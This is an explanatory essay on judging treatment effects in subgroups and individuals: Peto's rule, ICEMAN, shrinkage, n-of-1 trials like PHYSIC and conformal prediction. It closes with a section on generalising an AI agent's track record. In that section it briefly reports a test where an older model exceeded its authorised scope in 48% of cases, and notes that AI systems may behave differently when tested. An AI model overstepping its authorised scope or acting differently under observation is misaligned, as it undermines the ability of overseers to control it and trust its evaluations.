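Because subgroup results are so unreliable, Peto argues that the overall proportional effect is usually the best guide to the effect in each subgroup, and that doctors should give the subgroup's own result little weight. They should then apply the overall proportional effect to the patient's absolute risk. In ISIS-2, aspirin lowered the risk of death by about 21% (Peto's figure of 23% is the reduction in the odds). By this rule, aspirin lowers each patient's risk by about a fifth, whatever their sex or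 star sign.

Peto allows some exceptions. A single subgroup analysis deserves more weight if researchers planned it and predicted the direction of the difference, as when they expected clot-dissolving drugs to work better the sooner patients got them. Researchers can also look at a related outcome that gives clearer results. In breast cancer, for example, subgroup differences in recurrence may be more stable than differences in deaths.

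In 2010, Kent, Rothwell and colleagues proposed that every major trial report how the treatment's effect varies with baseline risk. Like Peto, they distrust ordinary subgroup analysis. They recommend a single planned test of whether the effect varies with a risk score, which avoids most of the false alarms and is often better at detecting real differences. Even a mediocre risk model, with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.65, can do better than testing strong risk factors one at a time. They would allow a few other subgroup analyses if there is a strong reason for each, and label the rest as exploratory. Rothwell's *Treating Individuals 2* adds that researchers should state at the outset the expected direction and size of the difference, and any cut-offs.

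Peto agrees with Kent and colleagues that absolute benefit should guide treatment and that it depends on baseline risk. Kent and colleagues also accept a constant relative effect as the default when a test finds no interaction, particularly if the trial was large enough to detect one. But they disagree with Peto about whether to check that default. Peto thinks doctors can use a patient's risk without a formal subgroup analysis to support it, and that relying carelessly on such an analysis could do harm. Kent and colleagues reply that doctors who look only at the overall proportional effect will miss the low-risk patients for whom a fixed harm cancels the benefit.

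Kent and colleagues have the stronger argument here. A single planned test adds little risk of a false positive, and in some trials, such as those of defibrillators and heparin, the patients at highest risk did not benefit most. But most trials are too small for this test to be conclusive, so doctors will often still have to fall back on Peto's rule.

### The ICEMAN checklist

Readers can use a checklist called ICEMAN to judge a published claim of a subgroup difference without redoing the analysis. *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) describes the checklist, which has five main questions for a single trial. "Effect modification" is another name for an interaction.

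| Question | Least credible answer | Most credible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction? | They thought of it afterwards, or predicted the opposite | A protocol written beforehand gives the direction |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Earlier evidence points the other way | A closely related trial found the same thing |
| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | p above 0.05 | p of 0.005 or less |
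| Did they test only a few features, or correct for the number? | More than about ten, with no correction | Three or fewer listed in a protocol, or a correction |
| If the feature is a number, such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | They picked the cut-off that gave the biggest difference | They used the full range of values |

One answer in the worst category usually limits the claim to moderate credibility, and two limit it to low. Low credibility means a 25% to 50% chance that the difference is real, in which case the checklist advises using the overall result for everyone. If the chance is above 50%, it advises using separate estimates for each subgroup.

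The checklist's manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (2020), illustrates each answer with real trials. In one trial of surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery, patients on low-dose aspirin seemed to benefit less. The researchers had tested more than 20 features without correcting for the number of tests. When a later trial assigned aspirin doses at random, patients on the low dose did better.

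A tiny p-value isn't enough for a top rating. In a trial of tranexamic acid for bleeding after injury, the drug cut deaths from bleeding by 32% when patients got it within an hour, and seemed to raise them by 44% when they got it after three hours. The p-value for the interaction was below 0.0001, but the manual rates the claim only moderately credible and notes that no earlier trial had shown the same pattern.

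The manual also warns against subgroups whose membership the treatment can affect. In a trial of intensive insulin treatment in intensive care, the treatment appeared to harm patients who stayed less than three days and help those who stayed longer. But the treatment also shortened stays, so the short-stay patients in the insulin arm were sicker than those in the comparison arm.

The PATH Statement, by Kent and colleagues, recommends ICEMAN for deciding which interactions to include in a model. ICEMAN's cut-offs are arbitrary, as Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge, and the experts who designed it disagreed about them. Nobody has tested whether its ratings predict which subgroup findings can be replicated, because researchers rarely try to replicate them. Some findings that would rate fairly well have failed when tested again. In the PRAISE trial, researchers had planned to look separately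 at patients whose heart failure did not come from blocked arteries, and amlodipine seemed to reduce deaths among them (p < 0.001). Austin and colleagues report that a second trial in such patients found no effect.

### Shrinkage

A checklist pushes the reader to choose between the overall result and the subgroup's own result. Shrinkage combines them, and gives the subgroup more weight when it has more data:

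estimate = overall rate + w × (subgroup rate − overall rate)

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the subgroup's rate, and τ is the standard deviation the subgroups' rates would have if each subgroup had unlimited data. When τ is zero, as it presumably is for star signs, w is zero and the formula gives Peto's rule. Otherwise, as a subgroup gets larger, σ shrinks and w approaches 1.

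In the group where a program was right on 34 of 40 patients, the observed rate is 85% and the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 40), or 5.6 percentage points. If the program is right on 95% of patients overall and τ, the standard deviation of true accuracy across groups, is 3 points, then w, the weight on the group's own rate, is 9 ÷ (9 + 31.9) = 0.22. The estimate for the group is 95 − 0.22 × 10, or about 93%, with a 95% range of roughly 88% to 98%. With 340 right out of 400, the observed rate is still 85%, but the standard error falls to 1.8 points and w rises to 0.74. The estimate is then about 88%, with a 95% range of roughly 85% to 91%.

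These answers depend heavily on τ. With a τ of 10 points, the estimate for 34 out of 40 would be 87% instead of 93%. An auditor can estimate τ² by subtracting the subgroups' average squared standard error from the variance of their observed rates, but this estimate is unreliable with only a few subgroups.

Shrinkage can also hide a serious failure. The X-ray program was right on 59 of 100 bedside films. With an overall rate of 95% and a τ of 3 points, the formula gives about 85%, although the rate estimated from the bedside data alone is between 49% and 68%. A gap of 36 points would be almost impossible if subgroups differed by only about 3, so the auditor should conclude that the assumed τ is wrong for this group. When there is a known reason to expect a group to differ, it makes more sense to shrink its score towards results from similar groups, such as bedside films at other hospitals.

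### Audits that test thousands of subgroups

A drug trial usually reports a handful of subgroups, but software can check an AI model's results for every combination of recorded features and for any groups that a discovery algorithm proposes. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 subgroups of 40 films each, and the model is truly 95% accurate in all of them. Each group has about a 1.4% chance of six or more errors, so about 14 groups will score 34 out of 40 or worse by luck alone.

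A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests would flag a group only if it had at least ten errors, which would remove nearly all of these false alarms. But it would also miss real weaknesses. If the program misreads one film in five in a group, that group would have fewer than ten errors, and so go unflagged, about 73% of the time.

Searching in one set of data and confirming in another works better. The auditor first lists every group with six or more errors, which catches the group with a one-in-five error rate 84% of the time. If the list has 20 groups, the auditor then collects 200 new films for each and corrects for 20 tests instead of 1,000. With that many films, the second test would almost never miss such a group, and it would clear nearly all the groups listed by chance.

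Austin and colleagues followed the same procedure when they tested their 24 links in the other half of Ontario's residents. This protects against chance findings only if the auditor fixes the list of groups before looking at the second set of data. If the auditor keeps revising the groups and checking them on the same held-out films, those films become part of the search. Some of the new cases should also come from other hospitals, where the weakness may be larger or smaller.

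### How much evidence to require

The right threshold for action depends on what each mistake would cost. Let P be the probability that a subgroup difference is real, M the cost of ignoring a real one and F the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is better when P × M is greater than (1 − P) × F, or equivalently:

P > F ÷ (F + M)

ICEMAN's advice to switch to separate estimates at 50% is right if the two mistakes are equally bad, but often they aren't. If aspirin works equally well under every star sign, withholding it from Libras would raise their risk of death by about 2.4 percentage points. If it does nothing for Libras, giving it to them would waste a cheap drug and expose them to some risk of bleeding. The harm from acting on a false difference (F) is much larger here than the harm from missing a real one (M), so a doctor should demand very strong evidence before withholding aspirin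 from any subgroup.

Missing a real weakness in the X-ray program is usually worse than raising a false alarm, because a miss can leave a collapsed lung untreated, while a false alarm means that a radiologist reads some films unnecessarily. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should arrange the extra readings once there is a 5% chance that the weakness is real. A result that isn't statistically significant can easily meet that standard.

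The harm from a false alarm depends on the remedy. Extra readings for one small group take little time, but extra readings for hundreds of groups could take up most of a radiology department's time. Retraining the program can make it worse for other patients, and switching it off where radiologists are scarce may leave patients without a prompt reading. A hospital can reasonably order second readings on weak evidence while it collects new films, then retrain or withdraw the program only if those films confirm the problem.

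## What can be known about one patient

Suppose a second trial has found the same subgroup difference as the first, and a patient clearly belongs to the subgroup. Her doctor knows how often people like her recover with the treatment and how often they recover without it. Even if both figures are exactly right, the doctor can't tell from them what the treatment will do for her.

### One patient, two possible outcomes

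In a hypothetical trial, 60% of patients recover with a treatment and 50% recover without it. Each patient has two possible outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, but researchers see only one of them. Statisticians call the unseen one the counterfactual. If we could see both, we could sort patients into four groups: those who recover either way, only with the treatment, only without it, or in neither case. But the trial's results fit many mixtures of these groups.

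| What would happen to the patient | Nobody harmed | Outcomes unrelated | As many harmed as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Recovers only with treatment (helped) | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Recovers only without treatment (harmed) | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Doesn't recover either way | 40 | 20 | 0 |

In every column, 60 of 100 patients recover with treatment and 50 of 100 without. The treatment might help 10% of patients and harm none, or help 50% and harm 40%. A larger trial would measure the two recovery rates more precisely, but it wouldn't show which of these is true.

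Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out how far the data can narrow the range. A harmed patient must be someone who would recover without treatment and would not recover with it. With p₁ for the recovery rate with treatment and p₀ for the rate without:

largest possible share harmed = the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁

smallest possible share harmed = p₀ − p₁, or zero if that is negative

Recorded features such as age tighten these limits. Suppose half the patients are young, and 90% of them recover with treatment and 80% without it. The other half are old, and 30% recover with treatment and 20% without it. The treatment can harm at most 10% of the young and 20% of the old, so the maximum share harmed overall falls from 40% to 15%. But Kallus proves that the uncertainty disappears only if, in every group, the outcome under one of the two options is certain, and few medical subgroups meet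 that condition.

An assumption can narrow the range of possible harm. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* that it is usually mild to assume the two outcomes are positively correlated, because a patient in good general health tends to do better either way. Under this assumption, the middle column of the table is the worst case, with 20% harmed. But no trial can test the assumption, and it could fail for a treatment that rescues the sickest patients and endangers the healthiest.

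A doctor who has only the trial's results would make the same choice in all three columns, since a 60% chance of recovery is better than a 50% chance. The columns differ in how much the doctor could gain by learning how each patient would respond. A doctor who knew this for every patient could get only 60 of them to recover if the treatment harms nobody, but could get all 100 to recover in the last column.

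### Adding records from ordinary care

Records of what patients chose for themselves can mislead badly on their own. *Need for individual causal effects* gives the example of eight hypothetical patients for whom a new operation shortens life by two years on average, although three gain from it. If a perfect doctor operates on only those three, the surgical patients live 11 years on average and the others 5.4, so the operation appears to add more than five years to life.

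Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that such records become useful when combined with a trial, and can sometimes put narrow limits on individual effects. Suppose that in ordinary care, half of the patients from the 60% and 50% trial would choose the treatment, half would refuse it, and everybody would recover. Those who would refuse always recover without treatment, so they account for the whole 50% recovery rate in the trial's untreated arm. The patients who would choose treatment therefore never recover without it. By the same reasoning, those who would refuse recover only a fifth of the time when the trial gives them the treatment. The last column of the table must then be the true one.

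Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided" because it bases decisions on outcomes that nobody can observe. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues more specifically that an ordinary comparison of outcomes, given the same information, will always lead to the same verdict on harm. That is true in this example. Once the doctor knows what a patient would choose, she can treat that preference as one more feature that defines a subgroup and compare recovery rates among people who would make the same choice. Those rates are 100% against 0% for one group and 20% against 100% for the other.

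### The trouble with "responders"

The table also treats each patient's two outcomes as fixed, but for a problem that comes and goes, they may depend on the day. The eight surgical patients could each have only one operation, but people take paracetamol for many headaches. Senn (2018) points out in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* that a trial would give the same result whether paracetamol worked for everyone on 60% of occasions or for 60% of people on every occasion. Looking for a gene that identifies the people it works for would make sense only in the second case.

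Trial reports often call patients who improved "responders", as if response were a lasting trait. But the difference in response rates between a drug and a placebo does not show how many patients the drug helped. In a lecture, Senn (2019) gave an example based on 23 studies and 6,000 patients. Two hours after taking paracetamol, 59% had at most a mild headache, compared with 49% on placebo. On a simple (exponential) model of how long headaches last, paracetamol would produce this difference if it shortened every headache by a quarter. Every patient would then have benefited, and the extra 10% would be those whose headaches were shortened from more than two hours to less. In *Painful dichotomies* (2016), Senn calls the claim that 10% of patients benefited "completely unjustified".

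The same thing happens with scores. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* (Liu, Senn and Howard, 2025) simulates an Alzheimer's trial in which the drug reduces every patient's decline by half a point. If a decline of 0.75 points counts as "progression", the drug lowers the share of patients who progress from about 86% to 64%. (The paper puts the gap at 15 percentage points, but its averages and spread imply about 22.) A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the drug helped a fifth of patients and did nothing for the others.

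A patient's improvement since the start of a trial is no better a guide to the drug's effect on her. A woman may join a blood-pressure trial because she measured just over 130, then measure 120 on the drug. But her usual pressure may be 125, with the first reading taken on a day when it was higher and the second on a day when it was lower.

Senn also describes a trial that gave 71 patients two doses of the same drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither, 14 only to the higher dose and 8 only to the lower one. Those eight are hard to explain if response is a fixed trait, because a larger dose should work at least as well. Patients' responses were still somewhat consistent, since we would expect only about 13 to respond to both doses if each patient's two results were unrelated. But this consistency doesn't show that the drug suits some people better, because patients with mild disease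 might have improved both times on placebo.

Faulty labels also limit what software can learn. Norbury and Seymour (2018) explain in *Response heterogeneity* that programs for predicting response to psychiatric treatment are usually trained only on treated patients, each labelled "responder" or "non-responder". Such a program may learn to recognise people who would have got better anyway. One carefully tested program that predicted recovery on a particular antidepressant was right about 60% of the time in new patients. Senn's objection doesn't apply to trials that choose a marker in advance and test whether the drug works better in patients who have it, as cancer researchers did with HER2.

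### Looking for clues in the spread of outcomes

An ordinary trial contains one indirect clue about whether a drug affects patients differently. If the drug lowers everybody's depression score by two points, the scores shift but stay as spread out as before. If it lowers some scores by four points and others not at all, the spread will usually grow.

In *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020) looked for this in 222 placebo-controlled trials of 19 antidepressants, with 61,144 patients. For each comparison they divided the standard deviation of scores on the drug by the standard deviation on placebo, then pooled the ratios. The pooled ratio was 0.98 for scores at the end of treatment (95% interval 0.96 to 1.00) and 1.00 for changes since the start (0.99 to 1.02). No single drug stood out. A review of trials across medicine,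 *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, also found that treatment seldom made outcomes much more variable.

Equal spread doesn't prove equal effects, because of the last term in this equation:

variance on the drug = variance on placebo + variance of the effect + 2 × covariance of the placebo score and the effect

The covariance is negative if the drug lowers scores most in patients who would otherwise have stayed most depressed. The drug then pulls the extremes together, which can cancel the extra spread. Munkholm and colleagues think this unlikely, since the covariance would have to be exactly minus half the variance of the effect. But the correlation need not be strong. If scores on placebo have a standard deviation of 8 points, as in their simulations, a correlation of −0.25 would completely hide effects with a standard deviation of 4 points, twice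 the average benefit of about 2 points. And in medicine, sicker patients often benefit more from treatment.

So the meta-analysis is evidence against large differences in treatment effect that are unrelated to how ill the patient would have been without treatment, but it is much weaker evidence against differences that vary with that severity. Munkholm and colleagues conclude that doctors should assume the average effect applies to each patient. That seems right as a working rule, mainly because nobody has found a characteristic or blood test that reliably identifies the patients who benefit more.

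### Trials in a single person

To find out whether a drug suits one person, a doctor has to give it to her, take it away and give it again. An n-of-1 trial does this under controlled conditions. De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues (2025), in *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research*, trace the modern version to Gordon Guyatt at McMaster University and put the number of patients in published trials at over 2,000. A typical one runs as follows:

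1. The doctor and patient pick two options between which they are truly unsure, such as a drug and a placebo, and an outcome to measure, such as a daily pain score.
2. They divide the coming months into pairs of periods. The patient gets both options in each pair, in random order, so a slow change in her illness won't consistently favour one of them.
3. Somebody else prepares the capsules, so that neither doctor nor patient knows which is which.
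4. They leave a gap between periods (a washout), or ignore the first days of each one, so that the previous treatment can wear off.
5. At the end, they subtract one result from the other within each pair and look at the average difference and how much it varies.

A few pairs are weak evidence. If the two options were equally good, the drug would still do better in all of three pairs one time in eight, and in all of six one time in 64. Measurements taken close together also tend to resemble each other, so 30 daily pain scores carry less information than 30 independent ones, and standard tests that don't account for this can give the wrong answer.

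A repeated crossover trial puts many patients through the same procedure, and each patient must take every treatment at least twice. *Submitted for Your Consideration* explains that a simple crossover, in which patients take each treatment once, isn't enough, because a patient who did better on drug A than on drug B may just have had a good month. With repeats, researchers can measure how much the same patient varies on the same drug and check whether the differences between drugs are more consistent within patients than that variation would produce.

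### Four blood-pressure drugs

The Swedish PHYSIC trial is a rare large example. Doctors treat the four main classes of blood-pressure drug as equally good first choices, and the trial tested whether that is true for each patient. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* (Sundström, Lind and colleagues, 2018) describes the design. After two weeks on placebo, each patient took lisinopril, candesartan, amlodipine and hydrochlorothiazide in random order, for about eight weeks each, and repeated two of the four at random points in the sequence. A week of placebo separated the periods. Neither patients nor staff knew which drug the patient was taking. At the end of each period, the patient wore a blood-pressure monitor for 24 hours, and the main outcome was daytime systolic pressure.

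*Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs* (2023) randomised 280 patients with mildly raised blood pressure and a low risk of heart disease, and analysed 1,468 treatment periods from 270 of them. Patients differed in which drug worked best by more than chance would explain (p < 0.001). The study estimated that choosing the best drug for each person could lower systolic pressure by a further 4.4 mm Hg on average.

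That figure compares personal choice with a fixed choice of drug. Lisinopril did best on average, so a doctor could simply prescribe it to everyone. PACE-CME's *Substantial variation in SBP response to common antihypertensive drugs* (2023) puts the gain from personal choice over that policy at 3.1 mm Hg, which is probably the fairer measure of what personal testing adds. That gain is still worth having. Uppsala University's *Personalised blood pressure treatment more effective* (2023) quotes Sundström as saying that a change of drug can have twice the effect of doubling the dose.

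The drugs fell into two pairs, lisinopril with candesartan and amlodipine with hydrochlorothiazide. It mattered which pair a patient's drug came from, but the trial ruled out large differences within each pair. This makes biological sense, because lisinopril and candesartan act on the same hormone system. A patient might therefore learn most of what she needs by trying one drug from each pair instead of all four.

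The 4.4 and 3.1 are estimates from a statistical model, not results from comparing patients assigned to personal choice with patients assigned to usual care. The trial measured blood pressure rather than strokes. I.M. Matters (2023) adds that patients did not always take their tablets and that the trial tested one drug at a time, though many patients need two or more.

### Where repeated testing is impossible

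*Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) gives two conditions for such trials: the illness has to last, and the treatment's effect has to be reversible. Nicotine gum for ulcerative colitis, a long-term bowel disease, met both, and seven patients each spent two fortnights on the gum and two on placebo. Surgery, clot-dissolving drugs for stroke and any treatment judged by whether patients die don't meet both conditions, so nobody will ever measure the effect of most of the treatments discussed so far on an individual patient.

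Depression is a borderline case. Munkholm and colleagues note that symptoms fluctuate, antidepressants take weeks to work, and stopping them can cause long withdrawal effects. Psychological therapy is even harder to test this way, because a patient can't unlearn what she learned. The effects of exercise on type 2 diabetes are reversible in principle, but according to *Sources of Inter-individual Variability in the Therapeutic Response of Blood Glucose Control*, each round of training and its washout would take so long that probably no one will ever run the trial.

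### Weighing one patient's results against everyone else's

Araujo and colleagues recommend using shrinkage to combine a patient's own results with other people's, so that her own count for more as they accumulate. An auditor can use the same method for subgroups.

Suppose drug A lowers blood pressure by 3 mm Hg more than drug B on average. The true difference varies between patients with a standard deviation of 4, and one paired comparison in one patient has a standard error of 8. A patient tries both drugs, and B lowers her pressure by 5 more than A does. The best estimate of her true difference gives her own result a weight of only 20% and the average across patients the other 80%, so it still favours A, by 1.4. If B's lead still averages 5 after four pairs, the weight on her own results rises to 50% and the estimate favours B by 1. After twelve pairs with the same average lead, the weight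 is 75% and the estimate favours B by 3.

Changing drugs after a single disappointing reading is therefore often a mistake. Senn makes a similar point about cholesterol and pain scores, where the average of all participants can predict a person's next value better than her own single measurement. How much weight to give each depends on how much patients really differ, and only trials with repeats, like PHYSIC, can measure that directly.

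### Guarantees for predictions

We can't observe a treatment's effect on one patient, but we can usually check whether a prediction about her was right, for example that she would go home on the ninth day. This makes it possible to guarantee how often predictions will be right, provided we are careful about what the guarantee covers.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, adds a margin of error to any model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital after an operation. The hospital compares the model's predictions with the actual stays of 99 recent patients whose data wasn't used to build the model, and finds that the 90th smallest error is four days. If the model predicts seven days for the next patient, the hospital reports a range of 3 to 11 days.

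If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore at least 90%. The argument works even if the model is poor, though the ranges will then be wide. It fails if the hospital starts admitting a different kind of patient.

The 90% is an average over patients. Out of 1,000 patients, 900 might be straightforward cases whose ranges are right 95% of the time, and 100 might be frail patients whose ranges are right 45% of the time. That makes 855 + 45 = 900 correct ranges, or 90%. But a frail patient who relies on that figure has only a 45% chance of leaving within the stated range.

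A much better method would be right at least 90% of the time for every combination of features, whatever the population looks like. *Conditional Validity of Inductive Conformal Predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution-free Prediction Bands for Non-parametric Regression* (Lei and Wasserman, 2014) prove that no useful method can do this. When features such as age and blood pressure vary continuously, practically no earlier patient matches the new one exactly, so the data can't rule out that patients exactly like her have very different stays. To be right even then, a method has to give almost every patient an infinitely wide range at least 90% of the time.

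With an assumption about how risk varies, we can learn about one patient from others. If risk changes smoothly with age, for example, patients of 70 and 72 are informative about a patient of 71. Any guarantee about that patient then depends on how well the assumption holds.

A more modest aim is to be right 90% of the time in every possible group that makes up at least 5% of patients, without naming the groups in advance. *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that a method can achieve this by being wrong for only 0.5% of all patients. Even if every error falls on one group of 5%, that group's error rate is 10%. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions, no method can do much better than this crude solution. The hospital would have to set its margin by the largest errors on record, and most patients would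 get ranges too wide to use.

Guarantees are much easier to provide for groups named in advance. The hospital can collect the errors for frail patients and use the 90th percentile of those errors. If that is 12 days, a frail patient with a prediction of seven days gets a range of 0 to 19 days. This is little help in planning her discharge, but ranges set this way are right for 90% of frail patients. For a patient who belongs to several named groups, the hospital can use the widest of the groups' ranges.

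Each group needs enough patients of its own. With fewer than nine, the method can't give a finite range at the 90% level. With 19, the ranges are right at least 90% of the time on average across all the samples the hospital might have drawn, but about one sample in 20 gives ranges that are right less than 77% of the time. With 999 patients, that 77% rises to about 88%.

The guarantee also covers only the groups on the list. Among the frail patients, the new ranges could again be right 95% of the time for nine in ten and 45% of the time for the rest. The rest might be the patients who live alone, if nobody thought to record who does.

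## Whether an AI system's record on similar tasks carries over

Suppose a company's coding agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, has fixed 200 bugs without a mistake. By the rule of three, its failure rate on bugs like those is probably below 1.5%. Before giving it another bug, a manager must judge whether that bug is like the others, as a doctor must with a new patient. "Fixing a bug" is a category that people defined, like "pneumothorax", and it can hide subgroups. The next bug may be in a rarer programming language, or the agent may have less memory to work with. The test that checks its work may also be faulty, so that a correct fix fails and only a cheat passes.

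Most of the medical terms have a counterpart.

| In medicine | With an AI system |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Task description |
| Unrecorded subgroup | Difference in input, setting or incentive that the description omits |
| Treatment and dose | Model version, instructions, tools and memory |
| Case mix | The tasks that people choose to hand over |

The pneumothorax model did best on patients who already had a chest drain, and an agent can likewise do best on tasks where something in the setting reveals the answer.

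### Where the comparison with patients breaks down

An AI system is in some respects easier to study than a patient. An evaluator can reset an agent, change one sentence in its instructions and run it on the identical task, whereas a doctor can never treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Evaluators make this comparison routinely, but they need many runs of each version because the agent's answers vary from run to run.

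An evaluator can also create test cases for an AI system. A developer can write 300 debugging tasks with faulty tests, whereas a hospital can't produce 300 patients with a rare fracture. This also helps with the reference class problem. When a task belongs to two classes with good records but there are no figures for the overlap, the evaluator can create tasks that belong to both and run the system on them.

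An AI system's record is also less reliable because a developer can replace the model between one use and the next, whereas a tablet will contain the same drug next month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is a big improvement, but the old model's record did not predict the new one's, and another update could raise the rate. Even a rate of 0% in 50 trials would be compatible, by the rule of three, with a true rate of 6%.

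An AI system may also behave differently because it is being tested. A patient in a trial may take her tablets more carefully when a nurse counts them, but the drug does not react to the trial.

### How people judge which tasks are alike

People usually decide which tasks an AI system gets, and they generalise from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this habit the "human generalization function". They point out that it affects the accuracy people experience:

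accuracy in use = h₁a₁ + h₂a₂ + … + hₖaₖ

This is the weighted average from the X-ray example, except that h is the share of each kind of task that people choose to hand over, and people choose differently for different models. In an example adapted from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees the first model fail at everything except arithmetic gives it only arithmetic, and it is right every time. The same user assumes the second model can do all of mathematics, gives it 100 questions of each kind, and gets 200 right answers out of 300, so the more capable model has the worse record in use.

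Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. But a program trained on the judgements could predict from the questions whether somebody would change it, with an AUC of 0.81.

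People's expectations did not always match what the models could do. People who saw a model correctly answer a question about household saving expected it to manage basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B got the saving question right and the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly tracked which positions some football players had swapped into, then failed a nearly identical question about the same players.

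The paper's best-known result, that GPT-4 did worst of eight models when mistakes are serious, deserves less weight than it usually gets. The researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. For a user who wants to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored 0.379, while the best model, the much weaker Alpaca, scored 0.392. At that setting, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people had about the questions the model got wrong. People gave both models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. So they were about equally overconfident about every model's errors, and GPT-4 made fewer errors. For a user who wanted to be 90% sure, GPT-4 scored best.

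Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people assume problems that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but ChatGPT's success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. Participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard.

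Participants then had to choose between using a person and using the AI. They made 60 practice choices and saw the result of each. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems, which would solve an average of 14.4 problems out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving it everything. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants gave it everything, compared with 15% when it appeared as a "black box". Each condition had fewer than 60 people, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

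The same habit can also make people reject a good system. In a field experiment, parents saw equally useless answers from a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful. Some of the answers they saw were on the right topic, such as where to install a car seat when the question was which one to buy, while others were on a different topic. Among parents who saw the off-topic answers, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, a set of four experiments from 2026, found that people generalise more widely from an AI system's error than from a comparable human error.

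People may get better at this with practice. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested whether mistakes on easy tasks discourage people from relying on AI more than mistakes on hard tasks do. In an exploratory analysis, task difficulty mattered mainly to participants who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

Human judgements of difficulty sometimes predict how well a model will do. In *SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether models could predict the results of scientific experiments, models did better on the questions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible, but the models' own ratings did not predict their performance. In mathematics and coding, however, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that what is difficult for a language model differs systematically from what people rate as difficult. One likely reason for the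 contrast is that some experiments are unpredictable for anybody because the description leaves out what decides the result, and an expert can recognise that. A long sum is hard for people because human memory is limited, but a computer program need not have that limit.

### Skill on tasks that share a description

The clearest way to study a hidden difference is to change one thing and keep the task the same. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) changed the language of school mathematics problems, which leaves the required reasoning the same. They took 100 problems in English and had native speakers translate each one into 14 other languages, including Danish and Marathi. They then filled in new names and numbers to make 20 versions of each problem in each of the 15 languages, or 30,000 questions in all.

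They then tested a range of open-weight models, which anybody can download, and fitted an equation for the chance of a correct answer. In simplified form:

log-odds of success = model's features + language's features + leftover for the model + leftover for the language + leftover for this model in this language

The features include the model's size, the amount of text in the language on the web, and how much the language's grammar differs from English grammar. If these features explained everything, the leftovers would be zero.

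The language features explained 92% of the variance between languages, so they can be used to predict that models will do worse in Marathi than in German, and roughly by how much. But they explained only 23% of the variance specific to a model in a language, so it remains mostly unpredictable which models will do unusually badly in which languages. For example, Apertus-70B was predicted to score 75% in English based on its size and the language, but it scored 23%.

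Some failures of this kind may have little to do with mathematics. The models had to put the final answer inside a particular marker, and the researchers counted an answer without it as wrong. The models used the marker 94.5% of the time in German and 77.1% of the time in Marathi. A correct answer in the wrong format is still a failure for a user whose software reads the answer automatically, but fixing the format costs much less than training a better model.

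Testing a model on a few problems in a particular language provides information that general knowledge about the language or other models does not. When a model had not yet been tested in a language, the equation's prediction was off by 5.98 percentage points on average. Adding the model's results on just ten problems in that language cut the average error to 4.19 points.

The models also did about 3 points worse on the versions with new names and numbers than on the original questions. Some models may have been trained on the originals, which have been public for years, but new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. The drop ranged from 1.7 points in English to 5.5 in Russian, and the features that predict how well models do in a language did not predict the size of the drop. A record on published questions may therefore overstate a model's ability by different amounts in different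 settings.

The strongest available models, which that study did not test, are uneven too. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how much each of 269 ideas would improve or worsen a machine-learning program, then compared the predictions with the results. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49, where 1 means the predictions follow the results perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

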